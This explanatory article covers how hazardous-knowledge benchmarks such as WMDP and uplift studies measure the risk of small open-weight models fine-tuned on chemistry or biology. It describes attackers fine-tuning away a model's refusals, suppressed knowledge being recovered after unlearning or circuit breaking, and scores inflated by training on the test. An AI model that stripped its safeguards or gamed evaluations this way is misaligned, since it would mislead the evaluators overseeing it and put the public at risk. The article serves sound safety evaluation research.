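# Quiz scores and real uplift in evaluating AI models fine-tuned on hazardous knowledge

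## Fine-tuned specialists, knowledge quizzes and uplift

AI developers and outside evaluators test language models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this testing uses multiple-choice quizzes. One of the most common is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that excludes the most sensitive material. Quiz scores are easy to get and compare, but it is harder to tell from them how much a model would help someone complete a real task, especially when the model is a small one fine-tuned on a single hazardous subject.

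In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a language model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This is small compared with the freely downloadable 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. Somebody downloads the small model and trains it for a few days on chemistry papers and textbooks. Its score on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions rises from 40% to 60%, where guessing would get 25%. What can we learn from this increase about how dangerous the model is?

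When Reflection AI ran this quiz, the model received a question, four options marked A to D and the cue "Answer:", and the software checked which of the four letters the model rated most probable. The model wrote no text. Strictly, then, the gain means that the model now rates the right letter most probable on about 82 more questions than before. It is reasonable to guess that the model has learned some chemistry, but we don't yet know whether it could write a procedure that works, work out why one had failed, or guide a beginner through it.

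### Open weights and fine-tuning

The model in this example is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and modify them, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later study reveals a problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that slow, careful studies after release only make sense if the release can be reversed in this way.

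Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of data or tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on texts, adjusting its parameters slightly so that each next word of a passage becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires tasks whose results a grader can check, but no written example answers. A specialist is a model that has had further training on one narrow domain, and in practice it is usually small and open-weight. A generalist is a model trained for broad use and not tuned to any one domain.

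Developers have often judged open models by how reliably the published version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this the "one key flaw" of such testing, because a determined attacker would not use the published version. The released version of gpt-oss, a model from their employer, OpenAI, scored zero on one free-answer biology test because it refused to answer. That score would rise if someone trained the refusals away.

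Wallace and colleagues separate two things an attacker could change, a model's refusals and its ability in a chosen field. The second change need not be malicious, since someone who tunes a model for general science or network defense may also raise its hazardous abilities.

How far a test should go in drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, depends on the assumed attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. An estimate made for that attacker doesn't apply to a hobbyist tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented machine, or vice versa.

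### Five kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sorts biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. In a red-team exercise, people probe a model for harmful behaviour. This can prove that a failure exists, but Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it gives no stable basis for deciding whether a model systematically helps a whole population of users. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Benchmarks and controlled studies provide a better basis, and together they include five kinds of test, ranging from the furthest from real harm to the closest.

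The multiple-choice quiz is the furthest from measuring real uplift. A harmless example is "Which of these four instruments separates solids from a liquid by spinning?" Some harder quizzes have the model pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no credit for a partly right answer. This cuts the odds of a lucky guess to about one in sixteen for the shortest lists and one in a thousand for the longest. Both formats give the model the options. Reflection AI notes that a forced choice does not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation, or whether it could combine what it has learned across a multistep task. Running a quiz costs almost nothing, but writing a good one is expensive. METR estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research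 questions.

In a protocol task, the model has to write, correct or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. The open-ended version has no answer options to choose from. A harmless example is "Give the steps for growing baker's yeast in a flask, and say what to check if it stops growing." The effort shifts from writing questions to grading answers, since an expert has to write a marking scheme for every question and someone has to apply it. For one set of free-form biology questions, Reflection AI had three other language models mark each answer against an expert's scheme and took the majority verdict. Nobody tries to follow the procedure as part of the test. The task can also be artificial. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticizes the protocol section of LAB-Bench on these grounds, because its makers planted errors in public protocols for models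 to find, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

An agentic task goes further, because the model does the work itself over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the model writes a program for a small laboratory robot that moves liquids between tubes. The model can search the web and try its program in a simulator. Software then checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are right. Automatic checking makes repeat runs inexpensive, so most of the cost is in building the environment and finding people to compare with the model. Liu and colleagues paid biologists who could program $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. The 34 scored attempts across three tasks cost $6,800 and took, by their count, 175 hours of expert time. The three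 tasks cover only some of the steps in a longer chain, and none includes a person pursuing a goal of their own.

Computer-based uplift studies bring in human participants and compare those who have a model with those who don't. Such a study doesn't have to measure harm. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a harmless example in which five participants tried to reproduce the computed results of 20 published papers, by hand or with an AI agent. Biological versions take longer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on problems for up to 13 hours each, some with several language models and some with only the internet. Reflection AI ran a smaller planning exercise in which 20 people had five hours each, and brought in outside specialists to draw up a 14-part marking scheme. At ordinary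 pay for participants and experts, an exercise like this would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions. The output is still a document or a file, and Reflection AI notes that such an exercise cannot capture laboratory skill, hands-on troubleshooting, access to materials and equipment, or whether the plan would work.

Laboratory uplift studies are the tests closest to real harm, so their tasks must be safe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) strictly requires that the procedure use no hazardous material and that no likely mistake in following it produce any. Moving small measured volumes of liquid with a pipette meets this requirement, and it was the opening task in the largest public trial, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial offered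 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions each over eight weeks, which would have totaled close to 24,000 hours if everyone had attended every session. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year.

Even this study only approximates a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and Epoch AI warns that a study can overstate a model's help for that reason. A study can also understate the help, because a real attempt could run much longer than eight weeks and the attackers might be much more motivated.

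### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, but organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

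With success as the outcome, two probabilities are enough:

- difference = P(success with model) − P(success without)
- ratio = P(success with model) / P(success without)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of novices finish a task unaided and 4% finish it with a model. It is accurate to say that the model quadruples success, which sounds alarming, and also that it raises success by three percentage points, with 96% of people still failing. The ratio shows how far the model multiplies an existing risk. The difference is more useful for counting consequences because it can be multiplied by the number of people who would try. Ten attempts would give 0.3 extra successes on average, and ten thousand would give 300.

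*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to understand and has no units, which allows comparison between studies with different tasks. But the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the unaided rate, so it cannot be large when the task is easy. Epoch AI encountered this problem with a threshold Anthropic had set for one of its trials. The threshold was a fivefold gain on a baseline of 25%, which would require a score of 125%, an impossible result if the scale stops at 100%.

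At the other end, an unaided success rate of zero makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The sample must be large enough for that sign to be reliable, because if the true unaided rate is 10%, a group of ten will still produce no successes about 35% of the time.

Many studies have experts rate plans instead of recording success. Gupta and colleagues, for example, had experts score accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales. A ratio of ratings means less than a ratio of success rates because it depends on where the scale starts. An improvement from 2 to 4 on a scale that starts at 0 doubles the rating, but on a scale that starts at 1, the same improvement is from 3 to 5, which is less than double.

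Gupta and colleagues define working "without" a model as using public tools alone. They want this baseline stated in advance, along with the participants, the scenario's scope and the size of gain that will count as material. Reflection AI's 20 participants all had a model, half of them Reflection's and half a competitor's, so the study can show which of the two helps more but not how much either adds to a search engine.

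### The model's ability and the user's

A model can be good at a task but of little use to a particular person. The user may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may get a right answer and lack the skill to act on it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every study to have three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, a researcher can't tell whether a participant worked with the model or merely passed on its output.

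In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. METR describes a trial result as depending on both what the model can do and how well participants use it. It mentions that 40% of participants with a model in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Better users, or better software around the same model, could change the result.

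This leaves two unknowns about the 7-billion-parameter specialist, although someone looking only at its quiz score might see one. Vaccaro and colleagues list fine-tuning among the conditions a study should fix beforehand, along with the user's training and the tools around the model. Participants in both of the larger biology trials used general-purpose models from leading companies, so those trials did not measure how a novice would fare with a small fine-tuned model.

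### Why quizzes dominate

Epoch AI reviewed the safety reports of leading developers in 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One reason is that a quiz can be run in an afternoon. According to METR, a company has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Anyone can also rerun a quiz on the next model with the same questions and answer key, so scores can be compared across years and companies.

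Quizzes are also safer to publish. WMDP's questions cover knowledge that is related to the dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, so outsiders can read them and judge what they test. The marking scheme for Reflection AI's planning exercise could be hazardous, so its makers left out several key items.

Multiple-choice quizzes also work on models at any stage of training, which matters most for fine-tuning research. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a request for a protocol with more requests. Its quiz answers can still be scored, because one of the four answer letters always has the highest probability, and refusals can't interfere for the same reason. A researcher can therefore put the same questions to a model before, during and after fine-tuning and plot the scores on one line. Running an uplift trial at each of these stages would be too expensive.

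The cost of writing the questions reduces the price advantage of quizzes. METR observes that much of a quiz's value lay in showing that models did worse than experts, and that models now pass most new quizzes within months. Once models pass a quiz, someone has to pay for a harder one to be written.

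## What a multiple-choice hazard score measures

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to write. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for making it. Existing tests were private and covered only a few specific routes to harm, which limited outside research. Researchers also needed a target for unlearning, which means removing a trained model's knowledge of a chosen subject. WMDP now has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

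### Questions close to the dangerous ones

Academics and consultants in the three fields wrote the questions in WMDP. To keep it safe to publish, they worked out the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote questions on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, lies near it or is one component of it. One biology question is about which viral vectors (viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, something gene therapists deal with routinely.

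At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists screened every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the set against US export rules.

A model's average score also depends on the mix of topics the writers chose. An earlier version of the cybersecurity set had 2,225 questions, of which 1,455 were about finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them and only 21 were about gathering information on a target. Li and colleagues gave exploit-writing so much weight because it is often the hardest part of an attack and AI might help a lot with it. In biology, they covered the release of a pathogen mostly through the history of past programs, since anything newer could be sensitive.

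This caution weakens the score's validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* treats validity as a problem of generalization, because a score measures performance on particular questions and people want to use it to make claims about an ability. With WMDP, they have to infer dangerous knowledge from performance on questions about related knowledge, and then infer from that knowledge an ability to act on it.

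Li and colleagues checked whether the nearby knowledge tracks the dangerous knowledge. They tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Scores on the withheld questions fell along with scores on the public ones, so they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. This is fairly weak evidence. They tested only two models, and the withheld questions were multiple-choice too. The unlearning method also damaged the models' knowledge of introductory virology, so scores on an ordinary virology quiz would probably have fallen as well, making it look like an equally good proxy.

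They make no similar claim about practical ability. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Epoch AI also considers low scores reassuring and high scores ambiguous. It finds that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work, possibly because the makers wanted material for unlearning.

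### Right answers without the question

Some of a model's score may not come from knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) audited the biology questions and found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing. Exam writers often add qualifications to the true option to make it strictly correct, and word the false ones less carefully.

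They next gave three models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B still picked the right answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the published answers, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models were right on 405 questions. If their successes had been independent, we would expect about 180, so the models were probably relying on many of the same clues.

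O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions to make a "robust" subset of 868. Some clues remain in the subset, and by subtraction, the three models would still get between 27% and 34% of its questions right from the options alone.

The 405 questions still have some value, because their options are often full statements about biology, and a model that knows the subject may recognize the true one without needing the question. The same study provides some evidence for this, though it mainly tested whether removing text from a model's training data protects it against later fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and another on text without documents containing terms linked to dual-use biology. The ordinary model got 73% of the 405 questions right and the filtered one 49%. Removing those documents should have made little difference if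 the only clues were the length and wording of the options.

A second subset takes the options away. The software gives the model the question, measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation, and repeats this for all four answers separately. The model never sees them side by side. For an answer of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

- score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | question and earlier tokens)

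and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n matters because each extra token lowers the total probability, which would otherwise favor short answers. The method doesn't work for questions with options such as "All of the above", or for questions about which option is the "most" something. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 of these, leaving 1,076.

They ran their own unfiltered model and six other small open-weight models on all three sets. "Instruct" marks a version further trained to follow instructions.

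| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 questions, options unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |

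Every model scores lower on the robust questions, and lower still when it can't see the options. The ranking of the models also changes. Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered 6.9B model by eight points on the full set, but that lead disappears in the last column. Llama 3.1 scores highest on the full set, and Tulu-3 does without options.

The columns contain different questions, so format may not explain the whole drop. The robust subset leaves out questions that three models answered easily, and some of those may be easy in any format. The last column again includes at least 208 of the 405 guessable questions. Isolating the effect of format would require scoring the same questions in both formats.

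### Allowing for lucky guesses

A score of 52.79% doesn't mean that a model knows half the answers. Suppose that it knows a share k of them and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to

- k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For the unfiltered model on the full set, this gives (0.5279 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 37%. The same calculation gives 24% on the robust subset and 15% when the model isn't shown the options. For OLMo-2 7B, the three figures are 56%, 44% and 24%. The hypothetical chemistry specialist, whose raw score rose from 40% to 60%, would go from 20% to 47%.

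The correction only removes the effect of random guessing. Always picking the longest answer requires no biology, yet it scores 46%, which the formula corrects to 28%. A model with enough partial knowledge to rule out two options on every question, and which then guesses, will score 50%. The formula converts this to 33% "known", although the model isn't sure of any answer. It is safer to treat the corrected score as a distance above chance than as the share of the subject a model has learned.

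### Quizzes closer to laboratory work

Guessing earns a much lower score on the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, than on WMDP. Test-takers must select every true statement, so a blind guesser succeeds at most once in sixteen tries. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, about twice the average for virologists working in their own areas. After correction for chance, a score of 43.8% becomes at least 40% on the virology test, compared with 25% on WMDP.

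The questions also differ in content. They are about why a complicated virology procedure has gone wrong, and many include an image. Their writers aimed for problems that matter in practice and that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. Epoch AI considers this test substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, but remains skeptical of inferring uplift from any question set of this kind.

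LAB-Bench is broader than WMDP and less focused on hazards. The research organization FutureHouse built it to test whether a model could be a useful assistant in biology research. Its sections include manipulating DNA and protein sequences, interpreting figures, cloning, and laboratory protocols. They require skills that WMDP hardly tests, such as working from data. But a good score mostly reflects general competence in biology, because FutureHouse didn't choose the questions for their relevance to weapons. Tools can also affect the score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes versions of two LAB-Bench sections in which models can use tools, and warns that good tools may hide differences between the models themselves.

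Even the virology test presents a problem that someone has already noticed, described and turned into a list of statements, whereas a person in a laboratory may not notice a problem until much later. Like planning exercises, quizzes leave out physical laboratory skill and access to equipment.

People disagree about how much these omissions matter. Skeptics of AI-driven biological risk think physical skill and infrastructure are the real bottlenecks, so even a model with a perfect quiz score would make little difference. Epoch AI thinks this is overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skills far above other obstacles, some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories.

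Low scores can also mislead, because a model with little dangerous knowledge might still be able to use such knowledge when it has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered text did well once they had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may give limited extra help when it relies on a search tool, because the person could use the tool directly.

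### When most models know the answers

Recent open-weight models score well on WMDP. Reflection AI reports chemistry scores of 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Kimi K3 and 62.4% for its own Beam. Meta tested its Code World Model and three other open-weight models and found scores of 78–86% in biology, 65–77% in chemistry and 61–71% in cybersecurity.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by about five questions out of 408. On a quiz of that length, sampling error alone gives a 60% score a margin of roughly plus or minus five percentage points, so the hypothetical specialist would be indistinguishable from Beam and well behind the other three.

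Comparing scores across documents takes even more care, because evaluators collect answers differently. Reflection AI compares the probabilities of the four letters. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version for the UK government's testing software, has the model write out its chosen letter, so the model can lose a mark by refusing or formatting its reply badly. Meta had to use another language model to extract answers from some of its models' replies.

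Meta's cybersecurity results also allow a rough comparison between knowledge and practice. Of the four models tested, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest quiz score (70.5%) but solved the fewest hacking puzzles (7 out of 40), while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest quiz score (61.4%) and solved the most (11). The quiz would have been a poor guide to which of these models was the best hacker, though four models and a difference of four puzzles are too few to establish that higher quiz scores go with worse hacking. None of the models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even when given hints and the solution to each step they failed.

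Epoch AI described WMDP and LAB-Bench as largely saturated as early as June 2025, meaning that the leading models had come close enough to the top for the scores to reveal little about further progress. An average is a crude way to see this, since some questions may be useless while others still separate strong models from weaker ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, looks at the questions individually. For a four-option question, one common version is

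- P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The 0.25 allows for guessing. Researchers estimate all of these values together from a large table of which models got which questions right.

If two hypothetical models have abilities of 2 and 3, and every question has a discrimination (a) of 1.5, their chances of answering an easy question with a difficulty of −1 correctly are 99.2% and 99.8%, so that question barely helps show which model is better. On a question with a difficulty of 2.5, their chances are 49% and 76%. If weaker models get a question right more often than stronger ones, its discrimination is negative, and the answer key may be wrong.

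*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the method to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Between 1% and 3% of the questions were enough to predict the models' performance. This suggests that much of a long quiz is redundant for ranking models, although a question that adds nothing to the ranking could still cover important knowledge.

A single ability value can also be too simple, because a test may measure several abilities. BenchMIRT, a related tool from the research institute Ai2, estimates which abilities each question depends on. In one safety benchmark, it linked the harmful prompts more closely to safety and the harmless ones to general reasoning, a difference that the overall average obscured. A hazard quiz could have the same problem if some of its questions depend mostly on recall and others on careful reading.

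In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) used item response theory to find out what newer models can do that older ones couldn't. They found that many of the benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some harder tasks still separate the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. This is more worrying than improvement on easy trivia would be, though the link to real risk is based on theory, not on anyone's success in a laboratory.

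Questions that are too easy for the strongest models may still be useful for comparing small ones. The seven small models that O'Brien and colleagues compared scored from 53% to 72% on the full biology set, so WMDP does distinguish between them. But a specialist model could gain 20 points entirely on questions that leading general-purpose models already answer correctly, without getting any better at the difficult tasks where Ellison and colleagues found the recent progress.

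## What fine-tuning adds to a quiz score

Two people can agree that fine-tuning raised a model's score by 20 points and still disagree about what changed in the model. There are four main possibilities:

- It stopped refusing to answer.
- It got better at taking the quiz, by learning the format or picking up clues in the wording of the options.
- It started using knowledge it already had.
- It learned something new.

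Several of these can happen in the same training run, and the total score doesn't separate them. To measure how much each contributed, a tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with more than the model it started from.

### Refusals

Refusals lower a score only when the model has to write its answers, as in the free-answer biology test where the released gpt-oss scored zero. Training the model not to refuse should add little on a quiz scored by comparing the probabilities it gives to four answer letters.

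A gain from fewer refusals matters to a user, because a model that refuses to discuss a subject is no help with it. But the fine-tuning has added no knowledge, and the model may be no more useful than other open models that already answer such questions. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless material can undo a model's safeguards, so someone who only wanted a better chemistry tutor might produce the same gain by accident.

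The control is a non-refusing baseline, a version of the same model that answers every question but has had no extra training in the subject. If the released model scores 40%, the non-refusing baseline 50% and the model fine-tuned on chemistry 60%, the chemistry training can account for only 10 of the 20 points gained over the released model.

### Practice at taking the test

A student who has worked through many past papers usually does better in an exam than an equally knowledgeable student who has never seen one. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt described a similar effect in language models and called it "training on the test task". The model has been trained on questions like those in the test, though not necessarily on the same ones. They found that this training explains much of the difference in scores between models.

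O'Brien and colleagues wanted to show that filtering biology documents out of a model's training text had kept it from learning dual-use biology. But the filter might also have removed exam-style documents, so the filtered model could score badly just because it had seen fewer of them. They therefore trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, after removing any that their biology filter flagged.

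On the WMDP questions that are harder to guess from the options, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed at almost ten. This is good evidence that the filtered model's low score wasn't caused by a lack of practice.

Two points is probably a low estimate of what practice can add to other models' scores. The last stage of these models' original training already included 28.6 million documents of instructions and answers, many of them multiple-choice, so the models had little left to learn about the format. Oddly, practice also lowered both models' scores on MMLU itself by two to three points.

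Skill at multiple-choice questions is almost useless for real tasks, which don't come with four options. Testers can measure how much of a score gain comes from the format by fine-tuning the model on unrelated questions, as in this experiment. They can also check for shortcuts by giving the model the options without the question, before and after fine-tuning. If its score on this test rises too, the model may have become better at exploiting the options, although real knowledge can also help.

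Another control is to change the quiz format. O'Brien and colleagues altered their models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, in a way tuned to produce correct answers to 32 practice questions. This raised scores surprisingly well when the models could see the answer options, but it didn't work when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

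They call this speculation, and another explanation is possible. The filtered models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, when the options were hidden. A model with a little knowledge might be able to rule out a bad option when it sees all four, but not to rate the right answer as the most probable when it considers each one separately. A gain that disappears in the harder format is suspicious, but it could still reflect some knowledge.

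### Knowledge the model already had

Developers sometimes suppress a model's knowledge of a subject without removing it. Research on unlearning is useful here because the researchers know what the model could do before the suppression. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been treated with different unlearning methods. After modest retraining, two of them regained 27 and 30 points, averaged over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Those gains are larger than the hypothetical specialist's, but the models probably still had most of the knowledge before retraining.

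The evidence for recall is stronger when the gain appears in a subject that the training didn't cover. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on either biology or cybersecurity material brought back suppressed knowledge of the other. Since a text about computer security doesn't teach virology, the model must have kept its knowledge of virology in some form.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. When they applied it to their unfiltered model and then trained that model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression quickly wore off. Filtered models given the same training did not improve on the biology quiz, as we would expect if they had never learned the material.

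Training on Wikipedia text doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* used other suppression methods, and training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. Recovery after unrelated training is therefore strong evidence of recall, but a model that doesn't recover may still have the knowledge.

A more general control is to train the model on some facts and test it on held-out ones, which appear nowhere in the training material and can't be worked out from it. If the model also improves on those, it didn't learn them from the new text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the final score on held-out facts to measure recovered knowledge, because score increases are hard to compare between models with different starting scores. The tester still has to rule out better test-taking, which would also raise scores on held-out facts.

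Recalled knowledge can be a real help to a user. But if most of a fine-tuned model's gain comes from recalling what it learned before fine-tuning, the hazard was already in the model when its developer released it, and keeping chemistry papers away from the person who tuned it would have made little difference.

### New knowledge

New learning is easier to study in a model known to lack the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text and used them partly for this purpose. For both filtered models below, the main stage of training excluded the 8.42% of documents that contained at least two flagged biology terms. The "strong" filter was equally strict in the final stage, while the "weak" filter kept flagged documents that a second check found harmless.

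Before any fine-tuning, the models had these scores on the WMDP biology questions:

| Model | Robust questions, options visible | Options unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 34.68% | 24.44% |

The study also reports the unfiltered model's score on the robust questions as 42.97% and 43.55%, so differences of half a point mean little. The filtered models score 24% to 27% when they can't see the answer options, which is about what guessing would produce.

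O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about dual-use biology, using up to 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. That is a lot compared with earlier studies, but less than 0.06% of the original training text. They report that every model's quiz score improved, but that the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

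Some of the filtered models' gain was probably new knowledge, since they had so little to recall. But the training papers came from the same literature that the quiz writers had used for their questions, so the same amount of text from elsewhere in the field would probably have raised the score by less, even if the models learned just as much biology from it.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that their results are only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do, because a different method might have drawn more out of the models. They also think that an attacker would find it harder to get good training text than to run a few thousand more training steps.

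Whoever fine-tunes a model on a set of papers must already have them. The model might save that person some reading, but it could make more of a difference to someone who downloads it later and wouldn't have known which papers to look for.

Testers can look for knowledge that fine-tuning added by comparing gains on facts in the fine-tuning material with gains on facts outside it. Discoveries made after the original model's training ended are especially useful, because the original model can't have learned them.

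### Higher scores from false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to contain false information, and mixed the results into the last stage of the models' original training. One set of rewrites was supposed to look plausible to a non-expert. The other changed the text drastically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology.

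The researchers expected the false documents to lower scores, but the documents often raised them. They did seem to slow later fine-tuning slightly when the quiz showed the answer options. On the other tests, the documents did not help, and models sometimes scored higher with them than with filtering alone.

If a model can score higher on a biology quiz after training on false biology, a higher score does not by itself show that it has learned true biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the "biology-flavored" text made the models more attuned to biological concepts and so better able to use shortcuts in the quiz. They also suspect that they rewrote the papers too independently of one another to give the models a consistent set of false beliefs.

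The result surprised them, and they offer the explanation only as speculation. Alternatively, the rewrites may have kept some true biology. For the plausible set, Claude was told to keep common knowledge unchanged and alter only material at college level or above, and it may have missed some of the material it was meant to alter. A model trained on the rewrites could then have learned real facts along with the false ones. Answer-only scores from before and after the training would help decide between the two explanations, because they should also rise if shortcuts were responsible.

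Which explanation is right may not matter much for judging a specialist model. Fine-tuning a small model on unreliable text, such as forum posts or another model's mistakes, could also raise its quiz score. Users might then trust it more when they should trust it less.

### Using the quiz in training

If a developer trains a model on the 408 chemistry questions and their answers, the model can get a perfect score by memorizing the answers. We can then no longer use its score to predict how it would do on other chemistry questions.

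Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, trained two of the *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP biology questions and held others back:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the first column would overestimate the models by nine and 13 points. The second column is more accurate but probably still overstates their ability. Before this training, the models scored 52.79% and 39.91% on the full biology set, so they seem to have improved by roughly seven and five points on questions they had never seen. The comparison is rough, partly because the held-out scores varied by two to four points between runs. Much of the improvement could come from practice with the format, shortcuts or recall,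 since the held-out questions have the same writers and style as the training questions.

Rosati and colleagues argue that a filtered model's slower recovery doesn't have to reflect missing knowledge, because they could change how quickly the models recovered without changing the knowledge in them.

A quiz can also influence training even when none of its questions are in the training data. Suppose a developer tunes ten versions of a model and publishes the one with the highest WMDP score. Some of that version's lead is likely to be luck on those questions, so its lead would probably shrink on a new set. O'Brien and colleagues chose the text for the last stage of training partly with WMDP in mind, and stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the quiz. This was reasonable for a study that compared models with and without filtering, but it makes the unfiltered model's score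 a worse guide to its general knowledge of biology.

The WMDP quiz is public, so a tester who didn't train the fine-tuned model may have no way to know whether its training data included the answers. The usual remedy is to keep some questions private until training is over, or to write new ones.

### Splitting a 20-point gain

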